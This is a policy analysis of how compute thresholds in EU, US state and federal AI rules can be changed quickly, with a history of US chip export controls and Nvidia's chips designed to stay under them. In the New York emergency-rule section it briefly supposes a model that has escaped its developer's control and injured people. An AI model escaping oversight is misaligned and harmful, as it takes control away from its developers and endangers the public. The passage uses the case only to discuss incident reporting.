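### When the Commission calls a file urgent

The four weeks of public feedback are the easiest part of the timetable to cut. They belong to the Commission's Better Regulation rules, its internal standards for gathering evidence and consulting the public, and those rules permit exceptions. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot overrule them, examined three cases in which the Commission had used an exception to skip public consultation and an impact assessment. All three concerned proposals for legislation, not delegated acts.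 The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) describes what happened:

- In a 2025 proposal to reduce companies' duties on sustainability, the Commission cited the urgent need for competitiveness. It gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft, although even its fast-track procedure allows them 48.
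- In two 2023 proposals against migrant smuggling, it cited the operational needs of Europol, the EU's police agency. It could not show the Ombudsman a written record of the decision to skip the impact assessment.
- In the 2024 farming proposal, it cited protests by farmers, some of them violent. It consulted the four main farming organisations and deliberately left out other interest groups. It published its supporting evidence seven months after the proposal had become law.

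The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that these failings together amounted to maladministration. She accepted that the Commission must sometimes act quickly, but objected that it had interpreted urgency so broadly that any situation would qualify if its leaders said so. She also distinguished urgent matters from political priorities, which the Commission had tended to treat as the same.

The Commission replied that its Better Regulation rules do not bind it and expressly allow exceptions. It also argued that Parliament and the Council had confirmed the urgency of the farming proposal by passing it within two months, almost unchanged. This is weak evidence, because a quick vote shows that legislators supported the proposal, not that the Commission had no time to consult anyone else.

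In February 2026 the Commission agreed to record and publish its reasons for future exceptions and to consider clearer criteria for urgency. In April it listed the factors it would weigh: shocks or crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". Anjinho was still not satisfied when she closed the cases on 23 June. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), she called the political factor too vague. She also doubted the Commission's plan to rely mainly on a "call for evidence", which asks for views at the beginning, before the public can see which option the Commission prefers.

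Her reasoning would also apply, at least by analogy, to a compute threshold. The Commission could hardly claim that it had no time to consult on a number that commentators had been calling outdated for months. If it feared that developers would reposition themselves before the change, it would have a better case invoking confidentiality or security, which its rules also recognise as grounds for an exception. But skipping the four-week feedback period would gain it very little secrecy, because the adopted text must then wait in public for up to three months before it can take effect.

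### Designating a single model

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk without changing the threshold. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include factors other than compute. For models that power AI agents, the Commission has suggested that autonomy or tool use could be decisive, though it describes its views on agents as preliminary. It can also designate a model that passed the threshold if the provider failed to notify the Commission.

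Parliament and the Council have no veto over a designation, and Article 52 sets no minimum time for one. The article also does not mention a hearing before the Commission designates a model on its own initiative. The developer still has a right to a hearing under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires an institution to hear people before it takes an individual measure against them. EU courts have accepted an exception for asset freezes, where a warning would let the person move the money. The Commission might argue by analogy that it should not warn a developer who is likely to publish a model's weights. This argument would be much weaker if people could use the model only through the developer's own servers.

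A hearing beforehand is particularly important here because Article 52 makes a mistaken designation hard to undo. A developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then offer new reasons "that have arisen since the designation decision". If the Commission misread a test result when it made the designation, the developer could not easily present that as a new reason and would have to go to court.

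It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model. An anonymous website has claimed that it had designated three by May 2026, but no official source appears to confirm this. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, which should eventually settle the question.

Designation suits an emergency that involves one model, but it is a clumsy way to close a loophole that many developers use, because the Commission would have to make a separate case for each model, and the first decision would alert the other developers. The Commission could update the criteria in Annex XIII to cover the whole practice, but that would require another delegated act, with the same three-month objection period.

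### Changing how developers count

A loophole in the counting rules is easier to close. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines already count the compute used to generate synthetic data. If they were unclear about whether this includes data generated by another company, the Commission could revise them to include it, without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP on its own chips and left out a further 4 × 10^24 that another company used to generate training data for it, for a fee. The revision would raise the developer's total to 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold.

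Article 97 does not require the Commission to consult anyone about guidelines. It consulted before issuing the 2025 version and could do so again, but individual developers do not have the right to a hearing that they would have before a designation. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, also gives less formal guidance. It has published answers to frequently asked questions about how classification relates to compute thresholds, drawing on webinars and stakeholder consultations, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

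Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law, and a court may interpret it differently. A developer could ignore a revision to the guidelines and argue its own interpretation if the Commission tried to fine it. But few companies would want to risk a fine that could reach 3% of their turnover.

EU courts limit how freely the Commission can depart from its own published rules. As the European Ombudsman pointed out, it must have reasons compatible with equal treatment and must respect legitimate expectations. But this gives developers little protection against an openly announced revision. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), which the Ombudsman cites, the Court of Justice let the Commission apply new guidelines on cartel fines to cartels that had operated before it issued them, because the companies could reasonably have foreseen a change. By the same reasoning, a developer that had built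 its training around an obvious gap in the rules could not easily claim surprise when the Commission closed it.

The Commission has less freedom to relax how training compute is counted. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, so guidelines that counted only a model's largest single run would contradict the Act. The Commission would therefore need a delegated act to release many models from the duties.

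### The 2026 dispute over the number

Most of the pressure on the Commission in 2026 appears to have been for a higher threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex on 9 April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that it had not committed to doing so. He described the threshold as a product of 2023 and expected tens of models to pass it within months, which implies that those urging an update thought it covered too many models.

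The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the Act, had made a related complaint. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. They reasoned that systemic risk, as the Act defines it, comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Epoch AI's estimate of 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025 is compatible with their assumption, because one provider may have several models. But the largest known training run used about 50 times the threshold, so a model can now exceed 10^25 and still be far from the most advanced.

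The drafters' argument leaves open whether the threshold should rise. Someone who cares about how a model compares with the frontier will want to raise it, while someone who cares about what the model can do may want to keep it or, as algorithms improve, lower it. The Act supports both views, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models but also lets the Commission designate a model for its impact.

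An internal Commission note from early February listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on MLex's account of the note. The note also lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether that meant postponing it beyond 2026. This combination is awkward because, if the Commission raises the threshold, it will depend more on designation to catch dangerous models below it, and designation depends on those criteria.

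Parliament and the Council could have changed the 10^25 threshold themselves when they amended the AI Act in 2026. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and the resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force 250 days later, on 27 July. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems and, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* notes, gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcing the rules on certain general-purpose systems. It left the 10^25 presumption and the designation procedure unchanged. It added new subjects for delegated acts to Article 97, but did not shorten the objection period or introduce an urgency procedure.

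The Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act on the threshold since then. At the usual pace, even a draft published in early October 2026 would not have changed the threshold until late February 2027.

### Notice when the threshold goes up

If the Commission proposes to raise the threshold, developers must still comply in the meantime with duties that may soon disappear. Suppose the proposed threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer finishes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP two months before the change takes effect. The developer still has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. It could delay the release by two months, or release on time and hope that the Commission will not enforce a rule it is about to relax.

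The second choice is risky because Parliament or the Council may still object. If either did, a developer that had stopped its safety evaluations in expectation of the change would be in breach. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by promising not to fine developers whose models fall between the old and new thresholds. But this would in effect raise the threshold immediately, before Parliament and the Council had the chance to block the change.

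The Digital Omnibus caused a similar problem for companies with high-risk AI systems. Their duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They had known since November that the Commission wanted to postpone them, but they could not rely on the delay until the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, 34 days before the deadline. By then, a cautious company would have paid for much of the preparation, while a competitor that had counted on the delay would have saved the money.

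A higher threshold needs hardly any lead time, because the developers it releases from the duties have nothing to prepare. Once the Commission and the legislators have agreed on it, they should let it take effect the next day. The Commission could save 19 days by naming that date in the delegated act.

Consultation is a different matter, because governments would receive fewer reports of serious incidents and the public would lose the protection of compulsory risk assessments for the models that fall out of scope. The developers of those models would mostly welcome the change, so the Commission would have to seek criticism from others. It did not do this in the farming case, where it relaxed environmental rules after consulting only the organisations whose members would benefit. The sustainability proposal also reduced companies' duties, and the complainants objected that the Commission had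 invited far more business representatives than civil society groups to its consultation meeting. The Commission could not have justified its haste in either case by a fear that companies would reposition themselves, because it was making the rules easier to comply with.

The Commission would also have to decide what to do about models between the old threshold and the new one that still seem dangerous. These models would lose the presumption on the day the threshold rose. Unless the Commission had already designated them, their providers could stop reporting incidents and updating their risk assessments while it prepared its case. The Commission could use the months of the objection period to hear those providers and prepare the designations.

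## Thresholds written into statute in US states and in bills before Congress

No California agency can change the state's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, whereas the European Commission can adopt a new threshold itself, subject to a veto. Changing California's threshold takes a new law, and the same is true in New York and Illinois, whose laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers can usually see such legislation coming for months. Members of Congress have proposed giving federal officials more say over the threshold, but under one of their bills officials could only raise it.

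### Why California needs a new law to change one number

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The California Department of Technology must assess every year whether to update that definition and those of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The first assessment is due by 1 January 2027, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

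The department can only recommend changes to the threshold. The legislature wrote the threshold into the statute and gave no agency the power to change it, so a change needs a majority in both houses and, normally, the governor's signature.

California legislators twice considered delegating more authority. Amendments to SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, would have let a new Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, and wrote that regulation of such a young technology had to be adaptable. The power to update the definition would have partly met his objections, but the test would still have been based on size.

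An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, legislators replaced this power with annual recommendations from the department before passing the bill. The same round of amendments raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. All three changes favoured developers, which suggests that legislators removed the Attorney General's power partly to get the bill passed.

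Suppose the department recommends in January 2027 that California lower the threshold to 3 × 10^25. A legislator could introduce a bill that month, both houses would normally finish work on it by September, and the governor would have until October to sign it. An ordinary statute would take effect the following 1 January. Developers would have about a year's warning, compared with about 139 days for an EU delegated act at its usual pace.

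### What New York and Illinois let their agencies change

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may adopt rules "to implement" it. The office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements". The Act's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending the office the safety frameworks that large developers publish.

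Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this rulemaking authority as broad, but the authority probably does not extend to the threshold. The clause mentions reporting and publication but not the definition of a frontier model, and from 2028 the office must include any updates it recommends to the Act in an annual report. If the office could rewrite the definition alone, it would have little need to recommend a new one. A developer might also dispute the power to add reporting duties, because the Act lets the office "consider" them but does not mention adopting them. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the sentence with almost no purpose.

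The office may have some influence over how developers count computation. New York's Act counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but does not mention synthetic data. A developer could claim that computation used to generate synthetic training data does not count, and the office might respond with a rule that counts it as part of the original training run. A court could accept the rule as implementing the Act or reject it as an amendment that only the legislature can make.

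New York has delegated the power to create new reporting duties, for which surprise is least useful. The legislature must still act in public to lower the threshold, a change for which surprise is more useful.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same threshold but delegates less authority, as it appears to contain no general power to write rules. From 2029 the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security must report annually and may recommend updates to the Act. A more flexible competing bill, *HB4705*, provided for rulemaking by the Attorney General.

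SB 315 lets the agency decide what information large developers must give in their annual disclosure statements. The agency publishes the form on its website, and Illinois's general rulemaking law exempts standardised forms, so the agency could arguably add a question about planned training runs without consultation. A developer could object that a demand for new information is more than a matter of form and requires formal rulemaking.

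### What an emergency rule could do

California's Government Code, New York's State Administrative Procedure Act and the Illinois Administrative Procedure Act all allow state agencies to adopt temporary rules in an emergency.

| State | What the agency must find | Notice beforehand | How long the rule lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Immediate action is needed to avoid serious harm to public peace, health, safety or general welfare | Usually five working days, then up to 10 calendar days of review by the Office of Administrative Law | 180 days, with up to two extensions of 90 days |
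| New York | Immediate adoption is necessary for public health, safety or general welfare, and the usual notice would be contrary to the public interest | None required | 90 days, then renewals of up to 60 days |
| Illinois | A threat to the public interest, safety or welfare requires a rule sooner than the normal procedure allows | None required | 150 days, and normally not again within 24 months |

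None of these agencies could use an emergency rule to lower the 10^26 threshold, however serious the danger, because an emergency shortens the rulemaking procedure without expanding an agency's powers.

New York's office could use an emergency rule to add a reporting duty. The RAISE Act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and allows but does not require an amended report if the developer learns more. If a model had escaped its developer's control and caused injuries, the office might want daily updates. It could file an emergency rule that required them immediately, then use the 90 days to propose a permanent version. The necessary finding would be easy to make because the danger would already exist and the office would be seeking information about it.

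SB 1047 might have provided little secrecy under California's rules for emergency regulations. A Frontier Model Division using the general emergency procedure would have needed more than a fear that developers might rush, because California does not accept a finding based only on speculation. It would usually have had to notify its mailing list five working days before submitting the rule for review. Including the review, developers could have had up to 17 days' warning. A developer could not plan and complete a large training run in that time, but it could release a model it had already finished.

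### How developers could use the months of warning

SB 53 was before the legislature from 7 January to 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Its main transparency duties first appeared in the bill in July, giving developers a little under six months before they took effect. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, 280 days before it takes effect. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 179 days before it takes effect.

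A developer with 100,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips running at 40% of full speed could complete a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations in about 46 days. If Illinois lowered its threshold to 3 × 10^25 operations with the same 179-day lead time, the developer could start such a run on the day the governor signed and still have more than four months to test and release the model before the lower threshold took effect.

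Finishing training before a threshold is lowered would not free a developer from every duty. California and New York cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a lower threshold would also reach the developers of existing models. They would have to report later incidents and, if their revenue exceeded $500 million, publish a safety framework. But the transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, so a developer that released its model the day before the change would not have to report on that release. Developers therefore have an incentive to release early, which is worse for safety than training early if they cut testing short to do so.

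Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains" a frontier model, while California's definition covers a person who has trained one. For most purposes this difference doesn't matter, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions in the three states materially identical. But if Illinois lowered its threshold, a developer whose only large run was already over might claim that it was outside the definition. Legislators could prevent this argument by adopting California's wording at the same time.

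Moving a training run to another state or country would do very little to free a developer from these laws. The RAISE Act applies to models deployed in New York even if they are trained elsewhere, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that in practice the three laws reach every major frontier developer in the world. Any one of the three legislatures could therefore lower the effective threshold for the whole industry, but all three would have to act to raise it, because a developer exempted by California would still have to comply in New York and Illinois.

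Legislatures can also move much faster than they did with these laws. In California, an urgency statute takes effect immediately if two-thirds of each house (27 senators and 54 Assembly members) vote for it. The final text must normally be public for 72 hours before the vote, but legislators can insert it into a bill that is already near the end of the legislative process. New York's governor can waive a similar three-day wait by certifying that an immediate vote is necessary. A legislature that agreed on a lower threshold could therefore give developers less warning than many agencies do. But it would need to be in session, and its leaders would have to gather the votes without the plan leaking.

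### Three approaches in Congress

On 23 July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Lori Trahan among its sponsors. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to committees that day. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), also on 23 July. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. None of the three appears to have passed either chamber, and any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

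| Bill | Trigger | Who may change it, and how | Urgent route for changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | A new Under Secretary of Commerce may raise it by regulation | None that avoids a 180-day wait |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth more than $100 million | The Secretary of Homeland Security must update it by rule every year | No special route, though the general good cause exception would apply |
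| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 operations | The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, which Congress must approve | None |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Under Secretary would review the threshold at least every two years and publish the result. The goal is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. But if more efficient algorithms justified a lower threshold, the Under Secretary could only report that no increase was warranted, and lowering the threshold would take another act of Congress.

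A regulation raising the threshold could not take effect until 180 days after publication, so a developer that the Under Secretary had decided to release from the requirements would have to keep complying until then. A long wait would make more sense for lowering the threshold, which the bill does not allow.

The Secretary of Commerce could use emergency powers to suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk was too imminent to allow it. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, which Commerce did not do in its June letter to Anthropic. The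 powers would apply only to frontier models, so they would not cover a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. A state could probably no longer lower its threshold to cover smaller models.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give officials far more freedom. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and annually afterwards, and could widen or narrow them each time. Developers would know roughly when to expect each update, and a company near the limit could plan its releases around the annual cycle. The Secretary could also order an emergency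 shutdown after an incident, but could not use that power to change the definitions.

The trigger in Lieu's bill would also move between updates, because it depends on the price of cloud computing. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. If the price halved, the threshold would double to about 2.9 × 10^26 without anyone amending the definition. The Secretary determines the prevailing price, so a revised estimate alone could bring a model under the law or exempt it. The bill does not specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price, so a developer could argue that an older model is no longer covered because computing has become cheaper.

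Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A joint resolution needs the same votes and presidential signature as an ordinary law, so the Secretary's proposal would give official warning of a possible change without speeding up its approval.

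### Should the number stay with the legislature?

When a threshold is set in statute, legislators have to vote in public on which companies the law will bind, and voters can hold them responsible. Developers also gain some certainty when they plan expensive training runs. A statute is harder to abandon than an executive order. President Trump could end the federal reporting duty by revoking an order, but no governor could repeal SB 53 alone. A court also cannot strike down a statute because the legislature failed to hold a comment period, as it can with an agency's rule.

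People who want strict regulation have another reason to be wary of delegation: an agency that can lower a threshold can usually raise it too. Developers would lobby the agency as they lobby legislators, but with fewer people watching.

A threshold fixed in statute goes out of date, and the legislature may not get round to changing it. In CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, opponents argued that the bill's definition could come to cover smaller companies that adapt existing models, which legislators had not intended. The article also quotes a supporter who worries that the bill's modest standards might become locked in. They could both be right, because legislative delay would preserve a threshold low enough to cover small companies as well as duties too weak for large ones.

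Legislative control is hardest to defend when the problem is a loophole. A bill to close one reveals it to every developer that has not yet noticed it, and leaves it open while the legislature debates, which gives companies already using it months to lobby for an exemption. The public debate would be worth these drawbacks if the legislature were deciding whether to regulate a new group of companies, but they are harder to justify when legislators have already decided to regulate models of a certain size and a developer has found a way to leave part of the computation out of the count.

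A legislature could address this by keeping control of the threshold while expressly letting an agency define which operations count. It could also let the agency move the threshold within a fixed range, such as 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 operations. Legislators would then have voted for the strictest threshold the agency could impose, and developers would know it before planning a training run. A cautious developer would prepare to comply at the lower end, so it would need less notice if the agency had to act quickly.

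## The chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023 and the products designed to fit under them

No regulator appears to have tightened a compute threshold for AI models yet, so the best evidence of how companies respond comes from US limits on chip exports. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China. About a month later Nvidia, the leading seller of such chips, was offering Chinese customers a version that the rule did not cover. Commerce rewrote the rule in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip to comply. In April 2025 Commerce restricted that chip by letter. It did not ask for public comments before any of these three restrictions.

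### How a slower link took a chip out of the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first chip controls on 7 October 2022, arguing that China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces. A chip needed an export licence only if it reached both of these limits:

- a processing performance of 4,800, found by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on
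- a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, not counting memory

The transfer rate matters because a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a processing performance of 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes per second. The first figure was just above the rule's limit and the second was exactly at it, so BIS had evidently set the limits with this chip in mind. The A800, which Nvidia offered to Chinese customers by early November, had the same processing performance, but its links carried only 400 gigabytes per second, so it did not need a licence. By March 2023 Nvidia had also reduced the link speed of its newer and much faster H100 to make the H800.

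Slower links leave chips waiting for data, but buyers could tolerate the delay. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that closed the gap, stated that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

### What Nvidia knew before the rule came out

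Nvidia could move so fast partly because Commerce had already told it, in an "is informed" letter on 26 August 2022, that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. Under the export regulations, a seller may need a licence for an otherwise unrestricted product if it knows that the buyer will put it to a forbidden use, such as a weapons programme. An "is informed" letter removes any doubt about what the seller knows. It takes effect on arrival and binds only the recipient, and BIS does not have to publish it. The public learned of the August letter because Nvidia disclosed it to investors five days later.

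The letter also covered future chips that roughly matched the A100 in both processing performance and link speed. Six weeks before BIS published the limits, Nvidia therefore knew roughly where they would be and that a chip had to reach both to be covered.

The letter kept Chinese companies from stocking up on A100s and H100s, because the restriction already applied by the time they heard of it. But surprise could not have prevented the A800. If Commerce had named only the two chips in August and withheld the limits, Nvidia would still have read them in October. It might have brought out the A800 six weeks later, and could then have sold it for most of the following year. BIS lost far more time by choosing a measure that was easy to design around than by letting Nvidia see it early.

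### Changing the measure

The 2023 rule dropped the transfer rate and used total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's maximum speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, so the formula includes a 2 to count it as two operations. The A100 performs 156 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its processing performance under the old rule. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

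BIS also added a measure called performance density to stop buyers from replacing each restricted chip with several smaller ones. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Cutting an A100 in half would produce two chips, each with a TPP of 2,496 and half the original area. Their density would still be about 6, so both would need a licence.

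BIS created a reporting duty for somewhat weaker chips. A seller had to notify BIS before exporting them to China, and BIS then had 25 days to object. The duty covered data-centre chips with a density below 5.92 that had either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Density | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
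|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

BIS developed the new measure with an advisory committee of technical experts from outside government. BIS had also consulted its advisory committees before the 2022 rule. Committee members who worked in the industry may have guessed what was coming.

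### How thirty days became six

BIS announced the rule on 17 October 2023, with effect from 17 November. In a securities filing the same day, Nvidia (2023) said it would have thirty days before the rule took effect and listed the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090 among the chips affected.

Within a week, the government brought the effective date forward for some chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) describes a second filing, in which Nvidia said officials had told it on 23 October that the requirement already applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. These included the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, but not the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Nvidia had six days of lead time for its most important products instead of 31.

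Officials do not seem to have explained the acceleration publicly, but there is some evidence that Nvidia was rushing deliveries to China. On 1 November, Fortune (2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the mid-November date. According to the report, Nvidia might have to cancel orders worth $5 billion, but nobody has published the value of the chips it shipped early. The report does not show that Commerce acted because of the rush, although the timing suggests it.

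Some commenters on the 2022 rule asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for longer lead times, and one thought BIS had not been ready to explain the rule when it came out. BIS agreed that more time would reduce confusion and improve compliance. But it argued that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS never gave six months' notice, so this is a prediction, but it is plausible because buyers who expect to lose access to a product have an obvious reason to buy it early.

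The US government's decision to speed up its export curbs cost Nvidia little in 2023. The company told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. Four weeks later, it warned that sales to China and other affected destinations would "decline significantly" (King, 2023, *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*). Both statements can be true because Nvidia could sell other customers the H100s it no longer shipped to China.

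The restriction applied immediately to the chips that buyers most wanted to stockpile, while sellers of less sensitive products kept their month to prepare. This division was sensible, whether or not the government had planned it, and BIS could have written it into the rule from the start.

### The H20 and the letter of April 2025

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, which was 1.3% below the 2,400 at which the reporting duty began for chips of its density. Nvidia could therefore export it without getting a licence or notifying BIS. This time, Nvidia had to cut processing performance to stay below the limit. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, whereas the A800 had kept all of the A100's.

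Nvidia made up for some of this in ways the rule did not measure. BIS had dropped its limit on link speed, so the H20 could have the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. It could also read its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the standard H100. Memory speed is especially useful for running a finished model, because the chip repeatedly fetches the model's parameters as it generates text.

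On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to the filing that TipRanks quotes. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) noted that Nvidia had designed the H20 explicitly to comply with the earlier controls. Officials had again restricted what the previous measure allowed, and again without warning, citing concern about Chinese supercomputers. On 14 April they told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed it the next day.

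This time the surprise was expensive for Nvidia, which expected charges of $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter, alongside H20 sales of $4.6 billion. It had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s before the quarter ended on 27 April. The unshipped $2.5 billion is probably the best available measure of what was achieved by imposing the restriction immediately, because with a month's notice Nvidia would presumably have delivered those chips, and perhaps more. The $4.6 billion of sales is much weaker evidence of stockpiling, since Chinese companies also wanted H20s for ordinary use.

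The cost was much higher than in 2023 because Nvidia had built the H20 for a single market, and few customers who could buy an H100 would want an H20. The government had described its decision as "indefinite", but Nvidia announced in July 2025 that officials had promised to grant licences.

Since 2022 BIS had also restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers, which it defined by the total performance of a machine within a given volume. A buyer cannot avoid this limit by choosing slightly weaker chips, because a machine with enough of them would still reach it. The limit is hard to enforce, though. One commenter pointed out that a Chinese customer could buy a computer below the limit and quietly upgrade it later with parts from other suppliers. According to a research group quoted in the report on Fidelity's site, Tencent had probably breached the restriction by installing H20s in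 a facility used to train a large model. The total performance of a machine is closer to what BIS cares about, but an exporter can check a chip's specifications far more easily.

### Why Commerce did not have to ask first

BIS can change export controls without notice and comment, and unlike most US agencies, it doesn't have to show good cause to do so. *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts functions exercised under the export control law from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on notice, comment and the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. It also exempts them from the Act's judicial review provisions, so a company cannot use those provisions to challenge a rule as arbitrary or badly explained.

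BIS could use the exemption even when a change isn't urgent and creates no risk of repositioning, whether to correct a spelling mistake or to relax a control. The only advance warning the section requires is for the President to notify two congressional committees of proposed amendments and explain the reasons for them. Developers and chip sellers have no right to advance notice, although notifying the committees creates some risk of a leak.

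The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to take comments anyway, after each rule came out. When a commenter complained that BIS used to consult beforehand, the bureau replied that it had done so mainly in an earlier reform that moved products from the State Department's control list to its own. Those products were already controlled, so companies gained little by learning early what would change.

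BIS also used the 2023 rule to ask the public for suggestions on a loophole it did not yet know how to close. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in data centres abroad instead of buying them. BIS gave away little by describing this problem, because press reports and a commenter on the 2022 rule had already mentioned it. Commerce returned to the question in its remote-access rule of November 2026.

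The exemption covers a decision to treat access to a model as an export, which is why Commerce could restrict Anthropic's models overnight in June 2026. It would not cover a domestic reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, like the one BIS proposed in 2024.

### Errors found after the rules took effect

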